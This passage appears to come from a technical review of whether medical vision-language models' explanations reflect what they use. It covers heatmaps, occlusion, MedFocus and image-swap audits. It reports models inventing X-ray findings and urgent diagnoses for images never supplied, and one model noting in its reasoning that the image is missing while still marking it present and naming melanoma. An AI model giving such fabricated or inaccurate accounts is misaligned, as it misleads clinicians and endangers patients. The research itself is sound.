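Here *y* is the score for the answer, *A*ₖ(*i*, *j*) is the strength of pattern *k* at position (*i*, *j*), *Z* is the number of positions, and *H* is the heat. Suppose rounded corners have a weight of 0.8 and rib edges a weight of −0.1. A position where the corner strength is 2 and the edge strength is 1 gets 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.5. A position where the strengths are 0 and 3 gets −0.3, which the formula sets to zero.

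Grad-CAM gives each pattern a single weight, averaged over the whole film, so it can highlight a pattern in places where that pattern made no difference. In the later layers of a vision-language model, the vector at one image position also contains information from other positions, so heat over the lower left lung may not reflect anything the film shows there.

Attention methods use the model's attention weights. The simplest takes the weights from a single attention head, one of the many units that calculate them. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through successive layers to estimate how information travelled from the image to the answer. A high weight means the model drew on a patch of the image, but it doesn't show what the model took from the patch or whether that affected the answer.

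Occlusion covers one patch of the film at a time and records how far the probability of the answer falls. This is the comprehensiveness measure from earlier, applied patch by patch. Suppose a model gives "yes, pleural effusion" a probability of 0.90:

| Covered patch | Probability of "yes" | Heat |
|---|---|---|
| Costophrenic angle | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Haze over the lower lung | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Chest drain | 0.88 | 0.02 |
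| Upper lung | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The heat is highest over the angle, which this model mostly used. Redundancy is a problem here too. If either the angle or the haze is enough for a "yes", covering one might lower the probability only to 0.87, while covering both lowers it to 0.15. The map would then be almost blank over the evidence the model used. Covering larger patches reveals such combinations but locates the evidence less precisely.

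The easiest method is prompting, in which the user asks the model for the coordinates of the region that supports its answer. The reply is generated text, so it is no better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a rationale written afterward.

Developers of clinical products offer several of these maps at once. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a radiology model, argues that agreement between maps from different methods is more trustworthy than any single map. It also reports that the heatmap changes with the question, highlighting different parts of the same X-ray for a collapsed lung and for rib fractures. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model could highlight the ribs just by locating them, without detecting fractures.

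### Heatmaps against radiologists

The best-known test of heatmaps on chest X-rays used classifiers, which output a probability for each condition and write no text. In a 2022 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Saporta and colleagues compared seven attribution methods on ten conditions. These included fluid around the lung and an enlarged heart, and one category covered support devices such as tubes. According to AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'*, two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others, from Vietnam, outlined the same findings as a human benchmark. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* reports that the heatmaps consistently did worse than the human experts.

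The gap between heatmaps and radiologists hasn't closed since. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) checked whether the hottest point of a Grad-CAM map fell inside the reference outline, using 520 findings that have a human benchmark. The point fell inside for 57.5% of findings with DenseNet-121, an older type of network, and for 38.1% with a vision transformer, the type most vision-language models use to encode images. Radiologists asked to mark the most representative point placed it inside the outline 88.8% of the time.

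The result also depended heavily on the condition. With DenseNet-121, the hottest point fell inside the outline for 96.4% of enlarged hearts at one hospital, but for only 5.3% of cases of pleural thickening, a scarring of the lung's lining, in another dataset. An enlarged heart is big and always in the same place, so a heatmap can easily score well on it.

### Why overlap isn't faithfulness

This kind of comparison is still the standard test. *XBench* (2025), for instance, scores the maps of seven chest X-ray models by their overlap with regions that radiologists marked. The score is easy to calculate and clinically relevant, but it measures agreement with radiologists rather than faithfulness to the model.

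A faithful heatmap for the model that relies on the drain would highlight the drain, so it might score close to zero against a radiologist's box around the fluid. A heatmap that highlighted the costophrenic angle would score well but hide the model's reliance on the drain. A low score can therefore mean either that the heatmap method failed to find what the model used, or that it succeeded and the model used the wrong thing.

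Real networks do respond to things that no radiologist would draw a box around. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes an attention head that concentrated on the corner of the film in 123 of 200 chest X-rays, apparently because of text printed there. On one film, it gave the printed label 68 times the weight it would have had if attention were spread evenly. This is only one head, and the weight doesn't prove that the text affected a diagnosis. But a map of this head would get a low overlap score even though it might be an accurate explanation.

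The makers of Harrison.Rad also say overlap is the wrong measure, but for a different reason. A model can use the right region even if its heatmap doesn't trace the exact edge of the lesion. That is true, but a more forgiving measure would still compare the heatmap with a radiologist's opinion.

Adding controls makes overlap a somewhat better test. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) compared the overlap between heatmaps and radiologists' boxes with the overlap after shifting the boxes or placing them at random. For the vision-language models, the true boxes never did better than the controls. Two classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed the same tests easily, so the tests can be passed. The vision-language models' maps therefore don't follow the disease, but the models may still have used it without the maps showing it.

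To settle that, researchers have to find out whether the model used the region in the box. Lotfinia and colleagues covered the box with a patch and asked the question again. MedGemma 1.5 had answered 53 of 80 questions correctly. Covering the box changed 23 of those answers, while covering a corner changed four. So the box wasn't necessary for the other 30 correct answers. However, a human reader who took the same test changed only 15 of 65 correct answers, and that reader was presumably using the finding. Signs outside the box may have been enough, or the patch itself may have suggested that something was underneath.

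### The three filters of MedGround-Bench

Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) extended this idea in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*. Their benchmark, MedGround-Bench, keeps a radiologist's box only if a particular model's answer has been shown to depend on what is inside it. A heatmap that misses one of these boxes therefore leaves out something the model used.

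They started with three public datasets of boxed findings (ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR) and turned each finding into a question of the form "Is there evidence of [finding] in the image?" Every film showed the finding, so the right answer was always "yes". A question had to pass three filters:

1. The model answers it correctly.
2. RadEdit, a program that redraws part of an X-ray according to a written instruction, removes the finding from inside the box. The model's answer changes to "no".
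3. RadEdit redraws everything outside the box instead, once with the instruction to show no sign of the finding and once with the instruction to show no abnormality. The answer stays "yes" both times.

The second filter is a yes-or-no version of comprehensiveness, and the third is close to sufficiency. Edited images can also be used to test answers directly, but here they only select the questions. The wording model would fail the second filter because it answers "yes" to any film. The drain model would also fail if the drain lies outside the box. If the drain runs through the box, RadEdit might erase it along with the fluid, and the question would be kept for the wrong reason. The answer-first model, which relied on haze over the lower lung, would probably pass, because a box around an effusion is likely to contain both the haze and the angle. The benchmark can therefore show that a model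 used something in the box, but not which thing.

Xiong and colleagues asked each of six open models 6,170 questions twice, once for a direct answer and once for step-by-step reasoning. They kept 3,940 of the roughly 74,000 attempts (about 5%), 1,880 with direct answers and 2,060 with reasoning. The same X-ray can appear several times in this sample, for different models.

Many correct answers failed the later filters. Gemma3-4B, a small general-purpose model, answered 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly in direct mode, but only 3% of the questions passed all three filters. A model that tends to answer "yes" would produce this pattern. MedGemma-4B, its medical counterpart, answered only 58% correctly, yet 20% of the questions passed. For Lingshu-7B, another medical model, 4.9% of all questions passed, against 2.3% for the general-purpose model from which its developers built it. Part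 of this difference arises because Lingshu answered more questions correctly, but the share of correct answers that passed was also higher, at about 15% against about 9%.

The survival rate is a poor estimate of how often models use the right evidence, because the filters are strict to ensure that the surviving boxes are trustworthy. Most of the 95% of questions that dropped out did so because the model answered wrongly, or because it answered correctly but failed an edit. An answer can fail an edit even when the model used the right evidence. RadEdit may leave traces of the finding. A model may also recognise an enlarged heart by comparing its width with that of the chest, and no edit inside or outside one box isolates that comparison. The human reader's results on covered boxes suggest that redundant evidence is common too.

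### Eleven methods on verified evidence

Xiong and colleagues then tested whether 11 existing attribution methods could find the verified boxes. They converted each heatmap to boxes and scored these by intersection over union (IoU), the same measure of overlap as for the boxes in S-Chain. They also reported precision, the share of the highlighted area that lies inside the verified box, and recall, the share of the verified box that the method highlighted. These are results for direct answers, with IoU first and precision second:

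| Method | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.7% / 12.7% | 0.7% / 1.6% | 2.8% / 9.3% |
| Single attention head | 15.9% / 48.2% | 6.9% / 11.1% | 14.3% / 31.4% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% / 44.8% | 8.5% / 12.0% | 20.3% / 26.0% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% / 39.3% | 7.7% / 7.7% | 22.7% / 22.7% |
| Asking the model for a box | 8.2% / 15.2% | 2.5% / 3.2% | 7.6% / 13.0% |
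| Occlusion | 22.2% / 60.3% | 13.6% / 22.1% | 20.6% / 44.0% |
| MedFocus (their own method) | 54.3% / 64.7% | 14.9% / 16.0% | 33.0% / 41.1% |

Gradient-weighted attention had a recall of at least 99.9% on every dataset, so it must have boxed nearly the whole film. Its scores are therefore a baseline for a method that locates nothing. None of the other existing methods had a higher IoU on ImaGenome or PadChest-GR. Attention rollout and asking the model for a box had even lower precision than gradient-weighted attention, so a smaller share of what they highlighted was verified evidence than would be expected from a randomly placed box.

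IoU penalizes narrow heatmaps, though. The team's standard procedure kept only the hottest tenth of each map, while the verified boxes in ImaGenome cover about 39% of the film on average, so a map can lie entirely inside a box of that size and still get a low IoU. When the team tuned the cut-off separately for three of the methods, their average IoU rose to between 25% and 26%. A box around the whole film would score about the same (26%), so tuning seems to have helped mainly by making the boxes bigger.

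Occlusion does better when measured by precision. The area it highlighted was about one and a half times as likely as a random area to lie in the verified box on ImaGenome, and almost three times as likely on VinDr-CXR. Xiong and colleagues conclude that existing methods consistently fail. That fits the results for attention maps and prompted boxes, but it seems too harsh for occlusion, which finds some of the evidence and misses much of it. One would expect roughly this result when patches are small and evidence is redundant. Each patch was 8 pixels wide on an image 224 pixels wide, so covering one rarely hides a whole finding.

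### How MedFocus works

Xiong and colleagues' own method, MedFocus, covers whole anatomical regions instead of small squares. The 11 regions include each lung, the heart's outline and each costophrenic angle.

To find these regions on a new film, MedFocus starts from a normal X-ray on which they are already marked. It calculates how to rearrange the brightness of the normal film to match the new one while moving it as short a distance as possible overall. Disease can add or remove brightness, as when fluid whitens the bottom of a lung, so the calculation (unbalanced optimal transport) allows the two films to differ in total brightness. Each marked region moves along with its brightness, and a segmentation program called MedSAM then refines its edges.

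MedFocus next blacks out a box around each region in turn. It doesn't let the model write a new reply. It measures how much less probable the original reply becomes:

Δ(*c*) = Σₜ max(0, log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*, *q*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁) − log *P*(*y*ₜ | *x*(*c*), *q*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁))

Here *x* is the film, *x*(*c*) is the film with region *c* blacked out, *q* is the question, and *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the original reply. Suppose the reply is the single word "yes", and blacking out the left lung lowers its probability from 0.90 to 0.20. Then Δ = log(0.90/0.20) = 1.50. If blacking out the heart lowers the probability only to 0.80, Δ is 0.12, and MedFocus selects the left lung. It also tests four pairs of regions, such as both lungs together, to handle some cases where the evidence in one region is redundant with that in another. If no region or pair reduces the probability by more than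 a quarter, it returns the whole film.

For a written chain of thought, the formula adds up the drops in probability over every token. The total therefore measures what influenced the wording of the whole reply, which may differ from what influenced the answer. If the model has already written that the lung is cloudy, the final "yes" may stay probable even with the lung blacked out, while the description becomes much less probable. MedFocus would identify the lung whether the drop came from the answer or the description.

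The sum also grows with the length of the reply. The threshold for naming a region is a Δ of about 0.29, and a reply of 100 tokens reaches it if each token becomes 0.3% less probable. Increases in probability don't cancel decreases, so even random fluctuations raise the total. Xiong and colleagues found that MedFocus failed to name any region much less often when models reasoned first, and they suggest that reasoning makes models more likely to use anatomically meaningful evidence. Longer replies alone would produce at least part of this effect.

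### How much the lead means

MedFocus has the highest IoU on all three datasets. It beats the best existing method by 15 points on ImaGenome, 10 on PadChest-GR and just over one on VinDr-CXR.

MedFocus's 11 regions also come from ImaGenome. Xiong and colleagues can count the ImaGenome annotations in those same regions, so on this dataset MedFocus chooses from a short list of shapes that resemble the correct answers, while the other methods have to construct their own. Lungs appear in the verified evidence for 767 of the 804 ImaGenome samples, and MedFocus's choice included the left lung 75% of the time and the right lung 74% of the time. A method that always boxed both lungs might also do well and would be a useful addition to the comparison.

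The filters probably also favour broad answers. Questions whose evidence spans more than two regions made up 28% of the original ImaGenome questions but 45% of those that passed the filters, presumably because editing a larger area is more likely to change the answer. On VinDr-CXR, where the findings are smaller, a list of whole organs is of little use because MedFocus tends to name a lung when the evidence is a small nodule inside it. Occlusion has better precision than MedFocus on both VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR.

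The evaluation is also somewhat circular. The benchmark consists of cases in which changing a region changed the answer, and MedFocus has an advantage because it looks for regions whose removal changes the answer. But MedFocus never receives the verified boxes, and one of the team's experiments counts against circularity as the full explanation. When the team replaced the black boxes with realistic edits from RadEdit, the tool used to build the benchmark, average IoU fell from 37.9% to 32.3%. It should have risen if MedFocus were succeeding only by repeating the selection procedure.

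The team also compared each chosen region with a box of the same size elsewhere on the film. The original answer's average probability was 0.22 with the chosen region blacked out and 0.57 with the other box blacked out. Some difference was inevitable because MedFocus picks the region with the largest effect, but this one is large, and it supports the modest claim that MedFocus finds a region the answer depends on. It is less clear how much a doctor learns from the region's name. The name might well be "left lung" for the angle, drain and answer-first models alike, because a box around the lung can contain the blunted angle, the drain and the haze.

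### When average anatomy does as well

A heatmap can also overlap with the box a radiologist drew without depending on the patient's X-ray. Averaging the boxes for enlarged hearts over thousands of X-rays would produce a template that fits most new patients fairly well.

Researchers at the International Institute of Information Technology in Hyderabad used such templates to audit the heatmaps of four models: MAIRA-2, MedGemma-4B, LLaVA-Med-1.5 and the general-purpose LLaVA-1.5. MICCAI 2026, a medical imaging conference, accepted the work. According to *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the heatmaps were no more accurate than average anatomical templates on typical cases. The maps from MAIRA-2 and MedGemma showed that they depended on the image only when the finding was in an unusual place. The maps from the two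 LLaVA models showed no such dependence.

Typical cases therefore can't show whether a heatmap depends on the X-ray itself or only on the name of the disease. Similarly, Gosai, Kavishwar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Diagnosis*, found that GPT-4 did well at locating conditions with a fixed position on chest X-rays but struggled with those that can appear anywhere. A heatmap that marks the usual location of a disease can still be faithful if the model really examined that location, as a radiologist would. But its overlap score would be the same if the model had ignored the X-ray.

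The New Indian Express reports that localisation got worse when the Hyderabad team removed the diagnostic information. It also reports that Syed Faizan, the principal investigator, said the models may sometimes diagnose first and then use the diagnosis to place the heatmap. The heatmap would then be a post-hoc rationalisation. The result is consistent with this, but it could also mean that diagnostic information helps a model search the film more effectively.

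Two radiologists also rated the heatmaps for 124 cases. MAIRA-2's heatmaps overlapped best with the reference regions, but the radiologists preferred MedGemma's. The researchers suggest that a broader map can be more useful clinically, because a radiologist needs to examine the area around an abnormality to judge its extent. So which model is better depends on how agreement with radiologists is measured, and neither method measures which parts of the X-ray the models used.

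A heatmap in the right place also doesn't show what the model saw there. *Beyond Attention Maps* (2026) examined pairs of CT or MRI scans, one with contrast dye and one without, using questions that a model answered correctly only on the scan with dye. The model's attention followed much the same pattern on both scans, so a doctor with only the heatmaps would have had little chance of telling the wrong answer from the right one.

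## Explanations of images the model never received

A model can describe a scan in detail without having received one. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic questions about images without supplying the images. Most of the time, the models described the missing image as if it were there and based their answers on the description. The team calls this the mirage effect. It differs from an ordinary hallucination, such as a false detail added to an image the model did receive, because the model makes up the whole image.

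### Twenty kinds of missing image

The team's test, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories. One asks what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows, and others concern number plates, birds, circuit diagrams and paintings. The models received each question as plain text with no further instructions. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned a missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of replies that did neither.

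On average, the models answered with this kind of confidence over 60% of the time. When the team added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models. Mirages were less frequent in the companies' ordinary chat interfaces, but adding a line that gave the number of attachments as one brought them back.

When the team asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and cited its filtering units, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle and cited its branching fibres. The features cited in each reply fit the tissue named, so a pathologist who saw only one of the replies would have had no reason to doubt it.

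The mirage rate is probably somewhat imprecise. GPT-5 judged its own replies along with the others, and a confident one-word answer would count as a mirage even if it described nothing.

### Serious diagnoses from nothing

Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of image without providing them: a chest X-ray, a brain MRI, an electrocardiogram (ECG), a pathology image and a photograph of a mole. They repeated each request 200 times. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most frequent individual results, but replies naming a disease were more common in total. The diseases it named most often included melanoma, carcinoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

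The prompt falsely said that one image was attached. This makes the test harsh, but hospital software could easily create the same situation by adding such a line automatically when an upload has failed. The software might then show an urgent diagnosis instead of an error message.

*Hearsay* (Vohra, 2026), a follow-up study, examined what determines the invented diagnosis. It used almost the same prompt with three newer models and added a short description of the patient, such as "I am a 65-year-old white man". The models had to fill in a form with fields for whether an image was present, the diagnosis (which they could leave empty) and the reasoning. The study used 12 descriptions plus a version without one, and three kinds of image. It ran each combination 100 times with each model, which produced 11,700 replies. The models refused to diagnose in about 82% of them, according to Carnegie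 Mellon University's account of the work (Sapio, 2026, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data*).

The other 18% depended heavily on the model and on the patient's description:

- GPT-5.4 invented diagnoses for every type of patient. It named sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, in 77% of replies about the chest X-rays of young Black patients.
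- Claude Opus 4.7 refused in most conditions, but diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies to the 65-year-old white man with a "skin mole". It refused every time when the description was missing, and also when "skin lesion" replaced "skin mole".
- Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always refused. Its predecessor had usually named a disease in response to nearly the same request, so either the newer model is better at noticing a missing image or the form made it easier to refuse.

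In 62 of its 94 melanoma replies, Claude acknowledged in its reasoning that there was no image but still entered melanoma in the diagnosis field. It marked the image as present in all 100 replies. A program that collected only the diagnoses would have recorded melanoma without the caveat that a doctor would have seen in the reasoning.

One of Claude's diagnoses for a chest X-ray reads "Sarcoidosis (suspected, based on demographics and classic pattern)". The first reason is probably faithful, since the diagnosis depended on the patient's description. The second can't be, because Claude received no X-ray. Vohra notes that sarcoidosis is more common in Black Americans and melanoma in older white men, so the experiment can't distinguish a biased model from one that uses these statistics. But the statistics explain only which disease the models favour, not how often they name it. Sapio cites an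 estimate that fewer than one mole in 10,000 becomes a melanoma.

### What the mirage score measures

If models answer questions about missing images, some of their accuracy on medical benchmarks may have nothing to do with images. Asadi and colleagues measure this with a ratio:

mirage score = (accuracy without images / accuracy with images) × 100%

They calculated it for four models on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Each model averaged between 70% and 80%. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones towards the top.

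Lucky guesses inflate this ratio. On a hypothetical benchmark of 100 yes-or-no questions, a model that learns nothing from their wording might get 70 right with the images and about 50 right without them, by guessing. Its mirage score would be 50/70, or 71%, which is within the range the team found, even though all of the model's skill comes from the images. If the questions had four options and the model still got 70 right with the images, it would get about 25 right by guessing and its score would be 36%. Subtracting the chance result from both accuracies removes this inflation, giving (50 − 50)/(70 − 50) = 0 in the first case and (25 − 25)/(70 − 25) = 0 in the second.

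One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions in the version the team used, so its score needs this correction most. On MedXpertQA-MM, an exam-style benchmark with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them, which gives a mirage score of 67%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing from both accuracies lowers the mirage score to 52%, so chance accounts for part of the effect but far from all of it.

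The team also reports that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was larger than the gain from adding them. But according to counts elsewhere in the paper, Gemini 3 Pro answered 37.9% of the MedXpertQA-MM questions correctly without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points, which is slightly more than its accuracy without images. The counts may come from a separate run, but the claim looks less well supported for the strongest model than for the others.

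Answering a benchmark question without the image is less damning than inventing an X-ray report. The instructions for the multiple-choice medical benchmarks required the models to choose an option, and some questions include a clinical history from which a doctor could also make a good guess. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher when the prompt named the dataset, so familiarity with the benchmarks probably helped too.

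### A text-only model that explains X-rays

Asadi and colleagues tested how well a model could answer from wording alone. They used a small version of Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which couldn't process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with the X-rays removed. On test questions it hadn't seen, it beat every frontier model in the comparison and outscored the radiologists by more than 10% on average.

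We can learn little about radiologists from the comparison, because the small model had practised on 100,000 questions from the same source and the radiologists presumably had not. From that practice, the model could learn which kinds of option tend to be right and how the question writers phrase the wrong ones. The result does show that a high score on ReXVQA doesn't require the ability to read an X-ray.

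The model also wrote explanations that referred to visible findings, some of which Asadi and colleagues consider indistinguishable from the benchmark's own. This is perhaps the paper's clearest evidence about explanations, because the model had no image to use. It is a real version of the wording model from the earlier example, except that the wording model was given a film and didn't use it.

### Why guessing does worse

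To find questions that can be answered without an image, benchmark developers often tell a model that the image is missing and ask it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving out the image without telling the model. On all three benchmarks they tried, GPT-5.1 was less accurate when it was told to guess. On MMMU-Pro, a general academic benchmark, its accuracy was lower in 23 subjects, higher in five and the same in two.

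They suggest that the model weighs the options cautiously when it guesses openly, but that when it behaves as if it had the image, it also draws on patterns in the benchmark that it wouldn't cite as reasons. That is possible, but the experiment covers one model, and the instruction to guess also asked for a written reason, which alone could have changed the answers. It is clearer that a filter based on open guessing will miss many of the questions that a model can answer without the image.

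Their own filter, B-Clean, therefore doesn't mention that the image is missing:

1. Every model in the comparison answers the whole benchmark without images.
2. The researchers remove each question that at least one model got right.
3. Optionally, they train a text-only model on the removed questions and on any training questions, then remove whatever it can answer too.
4. The models answer the remaining questions with images.

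The team applied B-Clean to three benchmarks with three models and skipped the optional step. This removed about three-quarters of the questions from each benchmark. On MicroVQA, which uses microscope images, 240 of 1,042 questions were left, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% to 15.4%.

B-Clean may have removed many good questions. If a question has five options and the wording gives no clue, three models that guess independently will each be wrong 80% of the time, and all three will be wrong about 51% of the time (0.8³). B-Clean would therefore remove about half of an ideal benchmark. The questions it keeps may not all need the image, since all three models may have got a question wrong even though it could be answered without the image.

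The filter is still informative about MicroVQA. The other two models scored 22% and 23% on the remaining questions, so all three were close to the 20% expected from random guessing, even though they now had the images. GPT-5.1 scored below 20%, possibly because it repeated some of the wrong answers it had given without the images. The changes in ranking are less informative. Two models swapped places on two of the benchmarks, but they were only one or two points apart afterwards, and with about 500 questions that gap could be due to chance.

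### What a missing image can't show

None of these results shows that a model ignores an image it does receive, and Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim this. The angle model from the earlier example does examine the costophrenic angle when it has a film, but it might write the same sentence about a blunted angle if nobody attached one. Its explanation would then be made up, even though the same sentence is faithful when the model has the film.

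The mirage score has the same limit, because a model that can guess an answer from the question may still take it from the image when there is one. So fluent visual reasoning isn't evidence either way about whether a model used an image. To find out, researchers have to keep the question the same and supply a different image.

### Another patient's X-ray

For questions about whether a finding was present, the chest X-ray audit by Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the film with one from another patient. In a same-label swap, the other patient has the same status for the finding, so the right answer stays the same. In an opposite-label swap, the other patient has the opposite status, so the right answer reverses. A perfect reader would keep every originally correct answer after a same-label swap and change every one after an opposite-label swap.

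| System | Changed after same-label swap | Changed after opposite-label swap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3% | 53.6% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7% | 48.4% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6% | 15.0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Image-only classifier | 17.7% | 59.5% |

The first three models and the classifier clearly use the film, because their answers change much more often when the finding changes. LLaVA-Med doesn't use it. Mistral's answers change with the film, but hardly more often when the finding changes than when it stays the same, so it seems to respond to something other than the finding. All the systems fell into the same groups on a second dataset, CheXpert.

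Both swaps are necessary. When Lotfinia and colleagues first published the audit in June 2026, it included only the same-label swap, and they treated the 18% to 25% of answers that changed as the part that depended on the image. But a perfect reader wouldn't have changed any answers, so this swap alone can't distinguish a perfect reader from a model that ignores the film. They acknowledged that an opposite-label swap was missing and added it in a later revision. The revision covers only open models, so GPT-5, which was in the first version, has no opposite-label result.

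The revision also weakens an earlier headline result. In June, the team reported that a text-only model's accuracy on 80 cases was statistically indistinguishable from a radiologist's. In the new reader study, two radiologists scored 86.0% and 82.0% on a balanced set of 200, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%.

#### Ignoring the film or misreading it

Even the models that use the film kept about half of their correct answers when the finding reversed. It would be easy to conclude that wording produced those answers, but a model that reads the second film and misreads it will also fail to change its answer. The difference between the two columns of the table depends on how accurately the system reads the replacement films:

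difference = sensitivity + specificity − 100

Sensitivity is the percentage of films with the finding that get a "yes", and specificity is the percentage of films without it that get a "no". A reader who is right on 84% of both kinds, roughly the radiologists' level, would score 68 (84 + 84 − 100). The best system, the image-only classifier, scored 42. It receives no text, so it can't have relied on the wording, and reading films poorly is enough to explain a low score.

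The results varied by finding. When the film was swapped for one with the opposite label, the four systems that use the film changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed only 2% to 6%. A model may therefore use the film when asked about one disease but give almost every patient the same answer about another.

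Lotfinia and colleagues also removed the film. Gemma declined to answer every question about whether a finding was present, while Qwen kept 64% of its correct answers. Yet the swaps show that both models use the film when they have it, which supports the distinction between inventing an image and ignoring one. When a photograph of a cat replaced the film, Gemma usually replied that there was no chest, and neither Qwen nor MedGemma ever answered "yes".

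The choice of questions can hide all of this. In one part of the test, the finding was always present, so a text-only model that nearly always said "yes" scored 91.8%. For the questions that need the image, the team used balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on the "yes" and "no" cases, so a constant answer scores 50%. The text-only model scored 53.0% and Gemma 63.4%.

### Training that raises accuracy without the image

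The swaps test one-word answers, so they don't show what happens to the reasoning. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar and Krishna Murali, 2026) examines reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, the method behind MedVLM-R1. It compares performance with real, blank and mismatched images on four medical VQA benchmarks. One model was trained with this method on text alone and another on images with text. Both reached 63% on VQA-RAD, but the text-trained model kept 81% of its performance when the images were blank. On PathVQA, a pathology benchmark, it did better with mismatched images than with real ones.

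The study also counts cases in which a model makes claims about what the image shows but gives the same answer whatever the image. Cohere Labs Community's *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, a post about the study, gives the example of a model that described a normal liver on a CT scan when the image was a chest X-ray. That description was false, but in other cases the claims might be accurate even though the answer didn't depend on them. The count is therefore a more direct measure of answers that don't depend on the image than of false descriptions.

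#### How CORAL works

A larger team then tried to train the dependence on images into a model. Zafar, Krishna Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, built CORAL from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general-purpose vision-language model. During training, the model answers each question twice, once with the real image and once with a very similar image that has a different answer on record. The reward is

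*r* = 1 [if the answer is correct] + 0.5 [if the two answers differ]

A correct answer earns 1.5 points if it changes with the image and 1 point if it doesn't. A wrong answer earns 0.5 points if it changes and none if it doesn't. A model that always answers from the question's wording therefore can't get the full reward.

The second term rewards any change, even if the answer to the second image is wrong. The way the team chose similar images is also a problem. As they describe it, they compared the recorded answers for the two images, but those answers may belong to different questions. An image recorded with "left lung" counts as different from one recorded with "yes", though both might show an effusion. The term would then reward the model for changing an answer that should have stayed the same. Some pairs had the maximum similarity of 1.00, so a few of the images may have been identical.

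#### What changed after the training

The team tested four models on 100 questions from each of four medical benchmarks. The scrambled images are the originals cut into squares and rearranged:

| Model | Real image | Blank | Scrambled | No image | Same answer after scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% | 51.8% |
| Rewarded for answers, text only | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
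| Rewarded for answers, with images | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 60.3% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 69.8% |

CORAL's accuracy rose by 6.7 points with real images, probably not by chance. But it also rose by 7.5 points with blank images and by 16.3 with no image, so the improvement doesn't seem to come from better use of the image. Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the training questions came from three of the four test benchmarks, so CORAL may have learned more about that kind of question. The ordinary model trained with images showed a similar pattern and lost only four points without an image.

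The team's other main result is a fall from 14.0% to 6.0% in what they call visual hallucination, the share of questions that a model gets wrong with the real image and right with the scrambled one. The name is a little misleading, because the measure doesn't involve any description. The more desirable pattern, right with the real image and wrong with the scrambled one, also became less common, falling from 26.8% to 22.5% (calculated from the accuracies). CORAL simply changes its answer less often when the image is scrambled, as the last column of the table shows. Zafar and colleagues report this as an unfavourable result and call the method useful but incomplete.

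They also compared medical images with everyday ones, using the original model and related models. Replacing an image with a similar one lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical benchmarks, compared with 48 to 61 points on general ones. They take this as evidence that the models' answers depend only weakly on medical images. Some of the difference could instead arise because two similar chest X-rays often have the same correct answer.

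CORAL gives only short answers, with no reasoning. Even if the training had made those answers depend more on the image, it would still be unknown whether an explanation from the same model would describe what the image shows.

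## Changing the image and asking again

Replacing a patient's whole X-ray changes much more than the finding, so the answer may change because of the patient's build or the exposure of the film. A smaller edit can remove the finding and leave almost everything else in place. In *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision–Language Models*, Gurram (2026) erased polyps, tumours and other lesions from medical images, then asked the same question again. The study is a preprint by a single independent researcher, but its controls are unusually careful.

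### Erasing a lesion, and two control edits

The images come from public collections in which experts have outlined the lesions. They include colonoscopy pictures, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound, and CT and MRI scans. In each of 219 test images with a lesion, an inpainting program replaced the outlined area, plus a 5-pixel margin, with tissue that matched the surroundings. A model that had answered "yes" to "Is there a polyp?" should now answer "no".

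A model might also answer "no" because inpainting leaves faint traces and the model associates any trace of editing with the absence of a lesion. Gurram therefore made a control edit with the same program and the same shape, elsewhere on the tissue. This edit leaves every pixel of the lesion intact, so the right answer is still "yes".

Gurram trained one model on erasures without control edits. When a program not used in training edited another part of the image, the model reported 43.2% of the lesions as absent, though they were still there. Adding control edits to the training reduced the rate to between 16.0% and 23.2%, depending on what else the training included.

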